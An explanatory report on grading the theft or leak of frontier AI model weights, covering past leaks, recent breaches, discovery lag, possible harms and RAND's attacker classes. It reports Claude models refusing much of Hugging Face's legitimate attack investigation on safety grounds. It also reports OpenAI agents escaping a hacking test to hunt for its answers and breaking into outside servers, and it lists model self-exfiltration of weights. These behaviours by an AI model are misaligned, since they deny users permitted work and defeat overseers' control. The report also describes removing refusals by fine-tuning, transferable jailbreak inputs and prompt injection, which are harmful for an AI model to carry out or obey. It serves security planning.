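# Grading the theft or leak of frontier AI model weights by severity, recovery time and irreversibility

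## What are model weights, and what counts as compromising them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They encode the model's abilities, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep the weights secret. If somebody steals them or puts them online without permission, the company has to judge how serious the event is, what it can still recover, and whom it must tell and how soon. A government may have to make the same judgements with less information.

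A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is a neural network made of many layers of simple processing units, with connections running from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The model converts text into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. In the simplest case, a layer turns an input x into f(Wx + b), where W is a grid of weights, b is a list of other learned numbers called biases (usually counted among the weights), and f is a fixed, simple function. The last layer produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next.

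Training sets these numbers, rather than a programmer. The model predicts a piece of text, software measures the error, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to write. A second stage, post-training, changes the weights again to make the model more useful and to teach it to refuse some requests. The final weights are stored as a file. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that this file runs to terabytes for a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few terabytes fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

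### Why the file is worth so much

In RAND's comparison, an imitator without the weights needs the training data, the chips, the money and the developer's improvements in method, while one with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the plan of its layers) and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the file. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models work in (a thousand make about 750 words). It cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the same money would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

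By July 2026, the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to the uncertain estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The run that produces the finished model is also the smaller part of the development cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of models it released. The shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the rest of the money went largely to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Developers also pay salaries, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing models such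 as GPT-4. The finished weights reflect what the developer learned from all this spending, so a thief gets the benefit without paying for the failed work.

A thief who takes only the weights gets no training data in readable form, no training code and no record of which experiments failed, so the file is a poor guide to building the next model. He also doesn't get the developer's customers or the software around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model* from the *system*. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests, and the stolen weights come without those filters, which will be an advantage for some thieves.

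### Closed models and open-weight models

Most people who use a leading model never have access to its weights. They send a question to the company's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. A model offered this way is called closed. People may use it through a phone app or through an interface that lets outside programmers send requests and sometimes adjust the model for their own purposes, but the weights stay on machines that the company controls. The company can therefore watch for misuse, ban an account, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off.

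An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open source" normally means releasing more, including the training code and data, which most open-weight developers don't release. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared models to helpers, some of which companies control your dealings with and others "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

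Published model weights cannot be recalled. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments regulate open-weight models, makes the same point. For the same reason, nobody can meaningfully steal the weights of an open-weight model. RAND excludes such models from its study because guarding a copy is pointless once everyone is allowed to have one.

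The loss from a theft depends partly on how far the closed model is ahead of open ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lead at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". These are averages over general ability, but a closed model may be much further ahead in one dangerous skill.

### Kinds of compromise

A weight compromise occurs when someone accesses, copies, releases or changes a model's weights without authorisation. These compromises differ a good deal in what an outsider ends up with.

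| Kind | Example | What the outsider has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access without copying | An intruder logs in to the server that stores the weights and leaves without downloading them. | No copy, though perhaps an hour's free use of the model |
| Partial copy | Security staff cut the connection when a third of the file has gone out. | A fragment |
| Encrypted copy | A burglar takes a backup drive but not the key. | A file he cannot read while the key stays safe |
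| Theft | A spy agency copies the full weights and keeps them to itself. | A working model, in one or a few hands |
| Leak | An employee posts the full weights on a file-sharing network. | A working model, for anyone who wants it |
| Self-exfiltration | A model at work as a programming agent uploads its own weights to a rented server. | A working copy outside secure storage, perhaps with no person in charge of it |
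| Tampering | An intruder alters the weights so that the model writes faulty code for one customer. | No copy, but a hold over the developer's own model |

These examples are invented. RAND notes that leading models have leaked, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

The first three rows are the most likely to change under investigation. "No copy" often means only that nobody has found traces of one. An encrypted copy becomes a theft once an unauthorized person gets the key, and the same intruder may get it a week later. The value of a partial copy depends on how much of the model is missing, and which parts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which models an attacker who sends weights out over a server's own network, assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one but does not measure the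 difference. An attacker can also combine fragments from several intrusions. The size of the weights gives the defender some time. Sending a two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about four and a half hours, and someone may notice before the transfer finishes.

Tampering is easier to reverse than copying. If an intruder changes the weights, the developer can compare them with a clean backup and restore the original model. This assumes that a clean backup exists and that the developer can tell when the tampering began, and it does not help customers who relied on the altered model in the meantime. After a copy, the developer has nothing to restore, because its own file is intact and the loss consists entirely of the second file somewhere else. Ordinary practice for damaged systems therefore covers tampering fairly well, and what follows deals with copying and release.

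Other thefts from AI companies can look like weight compromises in headlines. In May 2026, hackers offered to sell nearly 450 repositories of source code, about five gigabytes, from the French developer Mistral AI, according to the Russian-language CNews report *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). The hackers said Mistral used the code for purposes including training and running models. Such code is not a runnable model, though it may help a rival or a later intruder.

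### Distillation takes no weights

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher". Developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but using it on another developer's models is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in *Fortune*, placed it in a years-old debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

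Even if the accusation is entirely correct, Claude's weights never left Anthropic's servers. The student model has its own weights, trained separately, and they imitate the teacher best in the skills that the questions covered. Anthropic lists programming, tool use and reasoning among the targets. A distiller also depends on continued access, whereas a thief with the weights has the whole model from the start and needs nothing more from its developer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. Anthropic can prevent further collection by closing accounts, but it cannot recover the answers already collected.

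Definitions of compromise vary. RAND's study includes "mimicry" of weights alongside theft and copying, and a rival can gain a lot from distillation. But distillation calls for a different response from theft because it is misuse of a service, and the company that runs the service can act against it.

### What makes a loss serious

Severity is how serious people judge an incident to be. That judgement can rest on damage already done, damage still possible, or both. When a bicycle is stolen, the damage is mostly done; when a password is stolen, it is mostly still possible; and when a secret is published, some is done and more may follow.

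Suppose the stolen bicycle cost €600. The realised harm is the countable damage that has already occurred. Here it is €600 and a walk home, nearly all of it on the first day. The hazard is the damage the lost item could do, whether or not it has done any, and for a bicycle it is close to zero. Recovery time is the time until a named thing is restored, so it depends on which thing is named. The owner can get to work by bus tomorrow, but may wait two months for the insurer to pay for a new bicycle.

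A stolen email password may cause no realised harm in the first hour, but the hazard includes everything in the account and every other account that sends its reset links there. The owner can change the password in two minutes, though, which makes the stolen one useless.

Now suppose the secret is the address of a witness in hiding, and someone posts it on a public forum. Again, there may be no realised harm in the first hour, but the hazard is that she could be killed. She can move and may be safe again after some months, so her safety has a recovery time, but the old address can't become secret again. Irreversibility is the degree to which no effort or delay can undo a loss, so the loss of secrecy is completely irreversible.

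Irreversibility is different from severity. Revealing the plan for a surprise party, for example, can't be undone but hardly matters. Hazard also differs slightly from risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. If a thief never runs a stolen model, it keeps its full hazard but poses little risk, at least until he sells it.

Copied weights resemble a stolen password in the first hour, but after that they are more like a disclosed secret, because the developer cannot make the copy useless. The owner of a stolen password can change it so that the old one stops working, whereas copied weights run on any suitable computer without the developer's permission. A leak is like a secret that has already been published, while a theft is closer to a secret that one person has learned and may or may not pass on.

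A grade turns such a judgement into a short label, either a number or a word, that people can act on before they know everything. It determines whom to tell (the company's board, its cloud provider, a regulator, an intelligence agency or the public), how quickly to tell them, and whether to assign one engineer on the next working day or a full team with outside investigators immediately. Too high a grade wastes staff time and money, and after a few false alarms recipients stop responding urgently. Too low a grade leaves other people less time to prepare. On the first day of a weight theft, the measurable damage may be no more than overtime for the staff who found it, so a grade based only on realised harm would be too low to prompt an urgent response.

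## What has happened so far, and how quickly was it noticed?

The weights of at least three well-known restricted models have leaked since 2022. Anyone could download the files, and the owners never got the copies back.

### Three leaks

NovelAI sells subscriptions to software that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder got into its private repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Its source code and image models soon appeared as a torrent, which lets users download files from one another's computers without a central site. NovelAI announced the breach about a day later, when the files were already spreading. NovelAI's image models were based on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model from Stability AI. Stability AI could do little more than ban the author of a popular free interface from its chat server for making the interface work with the leaked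 models. Hobbyists blended the leaked weights with others, and many later anime models, such as Anything V3, are widely believed to descend from the mixture. Deleting every copy of NovelAI's original files would not remove these descendants.

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan. There was no break-in, and any approved recipient could have passed the files on. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices under US copyright law, and GitHub removed a popular script for downloading the weights, but the torrent kept working because it had no central copy to remove.

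In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that LLaMA could help people commit fraud, write malware and harass others. No serious crime has been publicly traced to the leaked copy, which is mildly reassuring, but people usually can't tell from a text which model wrote it. Criminals could also soon legally download a better model, Llama 2, which Meta published on 18 July 2023, 137 days after the leak. Its largest version scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 63.4% for the largest leaked model.

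In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It was an early model that Mistral AI had given to a few customers. Other users noticed that it answered much as Mistral's closed models did, and about three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it. The copy was quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to fewer digits to save memory, which lowered its quality somewhat. Mensch said it also carried a watermark, which can help a company find out which customer leaked a file but does not affect how well the model runs. Mistral suggested that the uploader credit the company, and it left the files up. Users converted them into a form better suited to further training and built new versions from them. As with NovelAI,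 the documented damage is mostly the loss of exclusive use.

None of the three leaked models would be very valuable to a thief now. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, partly because of their "near-frontier performance". Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used one in July 2026 to investigate an attack on its servers. It had first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nobody would have used the LLaMA of 2023 for that work. The lack of documented harm from the three leaks is therefore weak evidence about the harm a stolen frontier model would cause today, since it may only show how little the older models could do.

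### A newer and murkier case

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates that bulletin to 9 October. Fireworks corrected it on 9 November. The attacker had reached stored passwords and keys, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

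The phrase could mean fragments of finished files or snapshots of models still in training. It is also unclear whether the attacker copied the weights or only had access to them, so the case lies somewhere between access without copying and a partial copy. The loss was probably modest either way, because Fireworks mainly serves models that are already open. This suggests that the exposed weights were customers' adaptations of those models rather than a frontier model.

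The attackers may not have wanted weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google investigators who had seen some victims incur over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Such a group can make money without running its own model. It may still pick up weights along the way, and would then have to decide whether to delete them, keep them or try to sell them.

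A second intrusion followed on 24 October through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. A person familiar with the matter said the intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

One of the customers, the software company Notion, received three different accounts of its loss within a week. Fireworks told it of unauthorised access on 2 November, when only synthetic test data was thought to have been exposed. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved. The final list came on 8 November and included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI, as UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports. A severity grade based on the first account would have missed the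 exposure of real customer data.

### How long discovery takes

Discovery lag is the time between a compromise and when the victim learns of it. It was short in the three leaks because the uploaders wanted people to find the files, whereas a spy would want the theft to go unnoticed. There is no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights from which to measure the lag, so the best available evidence comes from other intrusions. Two from 2026 have usable dates, though no loss of weights was reported in either.

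From 11 to 13 July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The models had escaped from a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and were looking for the answers to it. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so it knew within five days of the start. It reported access to internal datasets and several credentials, and had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

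OpenAI took longer to trace the attack to its own agents. It did so on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a joint investigation with Hugging Face. OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own servers by the time the two teams made contact.

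Learning the extent of the attack took even longer. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported at the end of July that the agents had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first announced. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and had also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

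The second incident concerns a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unauthorised access took place in June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September. The case is relevant here only for its dates, because a health insurance portal does not store model weights. Only the months of the access and its discovery are available, so the discovery lag was between 32 and 91 days. The government received the report 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

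| Incident | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Start of attack (11 July) to public disclosure (16 July) | 5 |
| Hugging Face | Start of attack to OpenAI tracing it to its own agents (20 July) | 9 |
| Hugging Face | Start of attack to OpenAI's published findings (26 August) | 46 |
| Medicare | Access (June) to OpenAI learning of it (August) | 32–91 |
| Medicare | OpenAI learning of it to the report to the government (10 September) | 10–40 |
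| Medicare | Access to the report to the government | 72–101 |
| Fireworks | Misuse found (6 October) to the update that mentioned weights (9 November) | 34 |

The Fireworks figure starts from the day the company noticed something, so it does not measure how long the intrusion went undetected. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first got the credentials, and the real interval may be longer.

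Seven intervals from three incidents are too few to support an average, and they probably make detection look faster than it usually is, because about 1,200 agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages are easier to spot than one patient person with a valid password. David describes a quieter incident involving Uber, a Fireworks customer. On 7 October, an attacker used Fireworks' genuine credentials to read driver's licence data from storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off, and it found out two days later, when Fireworks told it. For stolen weights, each day before discovery also uses up part of the exposure window, the period in which the copy gives the thief something that others lack.

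### Why few known cases does not mean few cases

Members of Congress have been trying to find out how often model weights are stolen or leaked. In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked nine questions, including how many Chinese nationals had access to weights, and requested answers by 20 May. They also asked whether the companies had any policy of telling the US government when they detected a security threat (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee and would probably not need to ask if the government routinely received such reports.

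In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and an account of their defences. He argued that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (machine-translated by Reuters). No reply to Khanna is publicly known.

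Alper also says that malicious actors are known to have stolen model weights in only a few cases. Bengio and colleagues knew of none in December 2025, but the two sources may differ on whether to count leaks. The November report from the House Homeland Security Committee doesn't resolve this. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and none of its five headline findings is about stolen weight files. The report also has a classified annex, so the public version is incomplete.

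A theft becomes publicly known only if the victim detects it, recognises that weights were copied, and tells someone who makes it public. Each step can fail. Copying leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing to alert the victim. Logs may be incomplete or show only a login that looks normal. A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet, because disclosure could worry customers and investors or attract other intruders. An intelligence agency may also want to watch the thief without alerting them.

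As an illustration, suppose that each theft has a probability *p* of becoming public, independently of the others. The probability that *n* thefts all stay hidden is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten thefts would all stay hidden about 0.1% of the time if *p* were 50%, but about 60% of the time if *p* were 5%, so an empty list of known thefts would be reassuring only in the first case. Nobody knows *p*, and it may well be closer to 5% for thefts by a capable state. Recent thefts are also less likely to have been discovered yet. If victims typically took a year to notice, most of the thefts of 2026 would come to light in 2027 or later.

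Thefts may be rare, because copying terabytes without being caught is hard, few models are worth the trouble, and a thief who sold access to a stolen model or used it widely would risk exposure. Leaks are easier to notice because they attract downloaders, and thousands of people were discussing LLaMA and miqu within days. The public record therefore probably includes nearly all leaks of leading models, but it could be missing most thefts.

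## What harm can a copied model do, and to whom?

A thief can do harm with a stolen model in roughly four ways: run it where the developer can't monitor its use, search it for weaknesses that also affect the public version, use it to catch up with the developer, or extract private text that it memorised in training. Each puts different people at risk, including customers whom the developer could contact within hours and people who have never heard of the company.

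### Running the model unwatched

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: refusals learned in training, separate classifier programs that look for abuse, and later checks that can lead to action against an account. Only the refusals come with a stolen copy of the model. In OpenAI's tests of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief would meet the same refusals at first but could keep trying for as long as he liked.

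A thief could also train away the model's refusals, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Experiments on open-weight models support this. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on further training and cut refusals to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. Newer models may resist such training better, and there is no public test on stolen frontier weights.

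Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5.1 would therefore have Mythos 5.1 too.

Many people try to misuse frontier models even when the developer is monitoring them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The people behind them ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to a news report carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station. These cases are evidence of demand, but they include only the misuse Anthropic noticed, and we can't tell from them how many of these users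 would have bought a stolen copy. Anyone who steals the weights also bypasses the classifiers, monitoring and access controls that Anthropic lists in a risk report, along with weight security, as protections against chemical and biological misuse.

Most victims of unmonitored use would have no relation to the developer. They might be patients of a hospital whose records criminals have locked, or pensioners who lose their savings to a convincing caller. A warning that a model had been stolen would help some of them. The hospital could install security updates and test its backups, and software companies could look harder for flaws in their products. The pensioners could do very little with the warning, because the next fraudulent call would sound much like the last one. Ordinary people could not do much about a biological weapon either, although health authorities could watch for unusual cases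 and suppliers of synthetic DNA could check their orders more carefully.

### Attacking users of the public version

After a theft, customers normally keep using the original model, while the thief can practise attacks on an identical copy. He can calculate how each change to an input affects the model's answer and try millions of inputs without the developer seeing them. Any weakness he finds is also in the original for as long as the developer serves the same weights, so one theft can affect every user.

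An attacker could use a stolen copy to find inputs that get past the public model's refusals. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) tested a weaker version of this attack, using small open models to find such inputs and then trying them on closed models. The inputs worked for roughly half of the harmful requests to GPT-4 but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. The open models had learned partly from ChatGPT's answers, which may explain some of the difference. Inputs found on an exact copy should work much more often than inputs found on a different model, but this is an inference. The public version also has filters, so an input that works on the copy may still fail against the full service.

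For customers, the worst danger is probably prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. Anthropic describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. The attacker then tried each of 54 scenarios 200 times. In the coding tasks, 58% of its attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against the newer Haiku 5.5. Either what the attacker learned on the earlier models did not carry over, or the newer model was harder to fool. Both explanations suggest that replacing a stolen model would protect its users, at least for a while.

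These customers are the easiest group to warn, because they have accounts. Once warned, they can remove an agent's access to payments and email, require a person to approve its actions, or switch to another model. Their own clients are less able to protect themselves. A patient, for example, may not know that her clinic uses the model to sort its letters, so she depends on the clinic to act on the warning.

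### Helping a rival or a state catch up

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, compares stolen weights, which are useful immediately, with stolen research methods. Methods take computing power and skilled staff to exploit, but a rival can apply them to one new model after another. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

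Stolen weights could help a rival considerably. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power for the same result. The stolen weights would close only part of that gap, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

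A rival can also use the copy to write code, run experiments and produce training examples for its own models. Developers' tests suggest that the model would help researchers but not replace them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test that Anthropic built from engineering problems its staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%, and it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. A company with fewer good engineers might gain more from the same model than Anthropic does.

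A state could also use the copy for spying and weapons work. Anthropic reports that models are making consistent progress on simulated tasks in both areas. Simulations are only indirect evidence of how a model would perform in real operations, where it has to cope with secret data, old equipment and people trying to mislead it.

The developer and its shareholders bear the commercial loss, but they can change their plans once they know the model has been copied. A rival company that catches up may not harm anyone else, since its customers may get a better or cheaper product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the overall social effect of spreading broad AI abilities highly contested. A hostile state, by contrast, could use the model to watch or attack people who have no dealings with the developer. Their governments could strengthen their networks after a warning. A dissident abroad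 could be more careful with her phone, but only if somebody knew which state had the model and told her.

### Recovering memorised text

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) examined 1,800 outputs from the early model GPT-2 that seemed likely to be memorised, and found memorised text in 604 of them, including some names and phone numbers. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

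Nasr's team extracted training data through the public service, so the danger exists even without a theft, but a thief could search for longer, without filters or limits on the number of questions. No one has published a measurement of how much more a thief could recover from a 2026 model. A thief who mainly wanted personal details would probably do better to steal a customer database, which is smaller and already sorted.

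Anthropic says that the training data for Opus 5.5 included user data as well as public web pages and private datasets. A leak of the weights could therefore expose customers, or strangers whose details were once online. The developer can't notify these people individually until it knows which passages the model memorised, and it may have no contact details for the strangers. Those affected could change an exposed password, but not a medical history. Memorised personal details also raise the question of whether the weights are themselves personal data.

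### How capable is the stolen model?

The size of the harm depends first on what the model can do. The large developers test for dangerous abilities and set thresholds above which they require stronger safeguards. They designed these thresholds for decisions about development and release, but the test results are also useful after a theft, especially if the model was tested without the safeguards a thief would leave behind. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 this way. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from the level of access it plans to give defenders, not the more restricted default.

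OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, its first model to receive that rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

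OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and, starting from an ordinary user account, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

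These are all measurements, although OpenAI made them on its own product. The claim that Astra could do the same to many critical systems is an inference, and the claim that a thief could use it to do so is a further inference. OpenAI says the model needs "the right tools and access", and a thief with only the weights would have to build or find the tools.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1, mainly because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had put in that class as a precaution. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, after expert testers found that it struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific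 errors that a non-specialist would miss.

These judgements are less firm than the labels suggest. Anthropic wrote in its account of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, noted how much the CB-2 decision depends on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for that threshold known to the reviewers dated from May 2026. Testers don't make weapons, so any estimate of casualties based on their results is an inference.

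A model below a threshold can still be very dangerous in the wrong hands, so a rating below CB-2 would be a poor reason to stop responding to a theft. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company believed the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The stolen model may also lack good test results. Developers keep unfinished and unreleased models on their servers, and a thief may take one of those. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

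### How much of it works, and on what?

An incomplete file may be useless. A copy with several layers missing will usually produce nonsense until someone repairs it, which could take a lot of further training. But a complete copy can be useful even if its weights have been rounded. People used the leaked miqu model, which had rounded weights.

A thief with a complete copy also needs hardware to run it. Suppose the stolen file takes up two terabytes. A server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold about 1.5 terabytes, so the thief needs two servers, or 16 chips. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the servers cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Rounding the weights to half as many bits would roughly halve the bill. That is still too expensive for most hobbyists, but a successful criminal group could afford it.

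More chips increase some harms much more than others. A single copy that finds one serious flaw in a popular browser may give its holder a way into millions of computers, so a hacker doesn't need a data centre. But a rival using the model to speed up research wants hundreds or thousands of copies working at once, as well as chips for training. For a biological weapon, laboratory skill is likely to be a tighter limit than computing power.

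### Who has the copy?

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop it. The figures below are upper limits for one operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
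| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 |

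The security level an attacker has beaten gives a first clue to who they are. Almost anyone could have robbed a company at SL1, whereas a theft from a company at SL4 would suggest a major state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. That would leave most of them exposed to OC4 operations, which RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 times a year. Her estimate is now old, and OpenAI, for example, has since added stronger protection and encryption for its weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

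RAND's classes describe the effort behind a theft but don't cover what the thief can do afterwards. A disgruntled employee in OC3 may manage to copy the weights but have nowhere to run them. An OC4 agency may have excellent hackers but hardly any AI chips. The classes also leave out intent, though a thief who wants to embarrass the company is less dangerous than one who wants to poison a city.

### One model, two thieves

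Suppose a criminal group of ten steals a complete model with Astra's hacking ability and Opus 5.5's knowledge of biology. The group has no data centre, so it rents two servers or uses someone else's cloud account without permission. It may need some weeks to get the model running, because people who can break into networks don't necessarily know how to operate large models. After that, it can use the model to look for new security flaws day and night and exploit them for ransom and fraud. The harm would probably start within weeks or months, and it would be visible because the group has to contact its victims to demand a ransom. The group has little reason to make a biological weapon, which would earn no money and attract a lot of police attention. The biological risk would be different if the group's aim were terror, because CB-1 is specifically a judgement about help for people without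 deep expertise.

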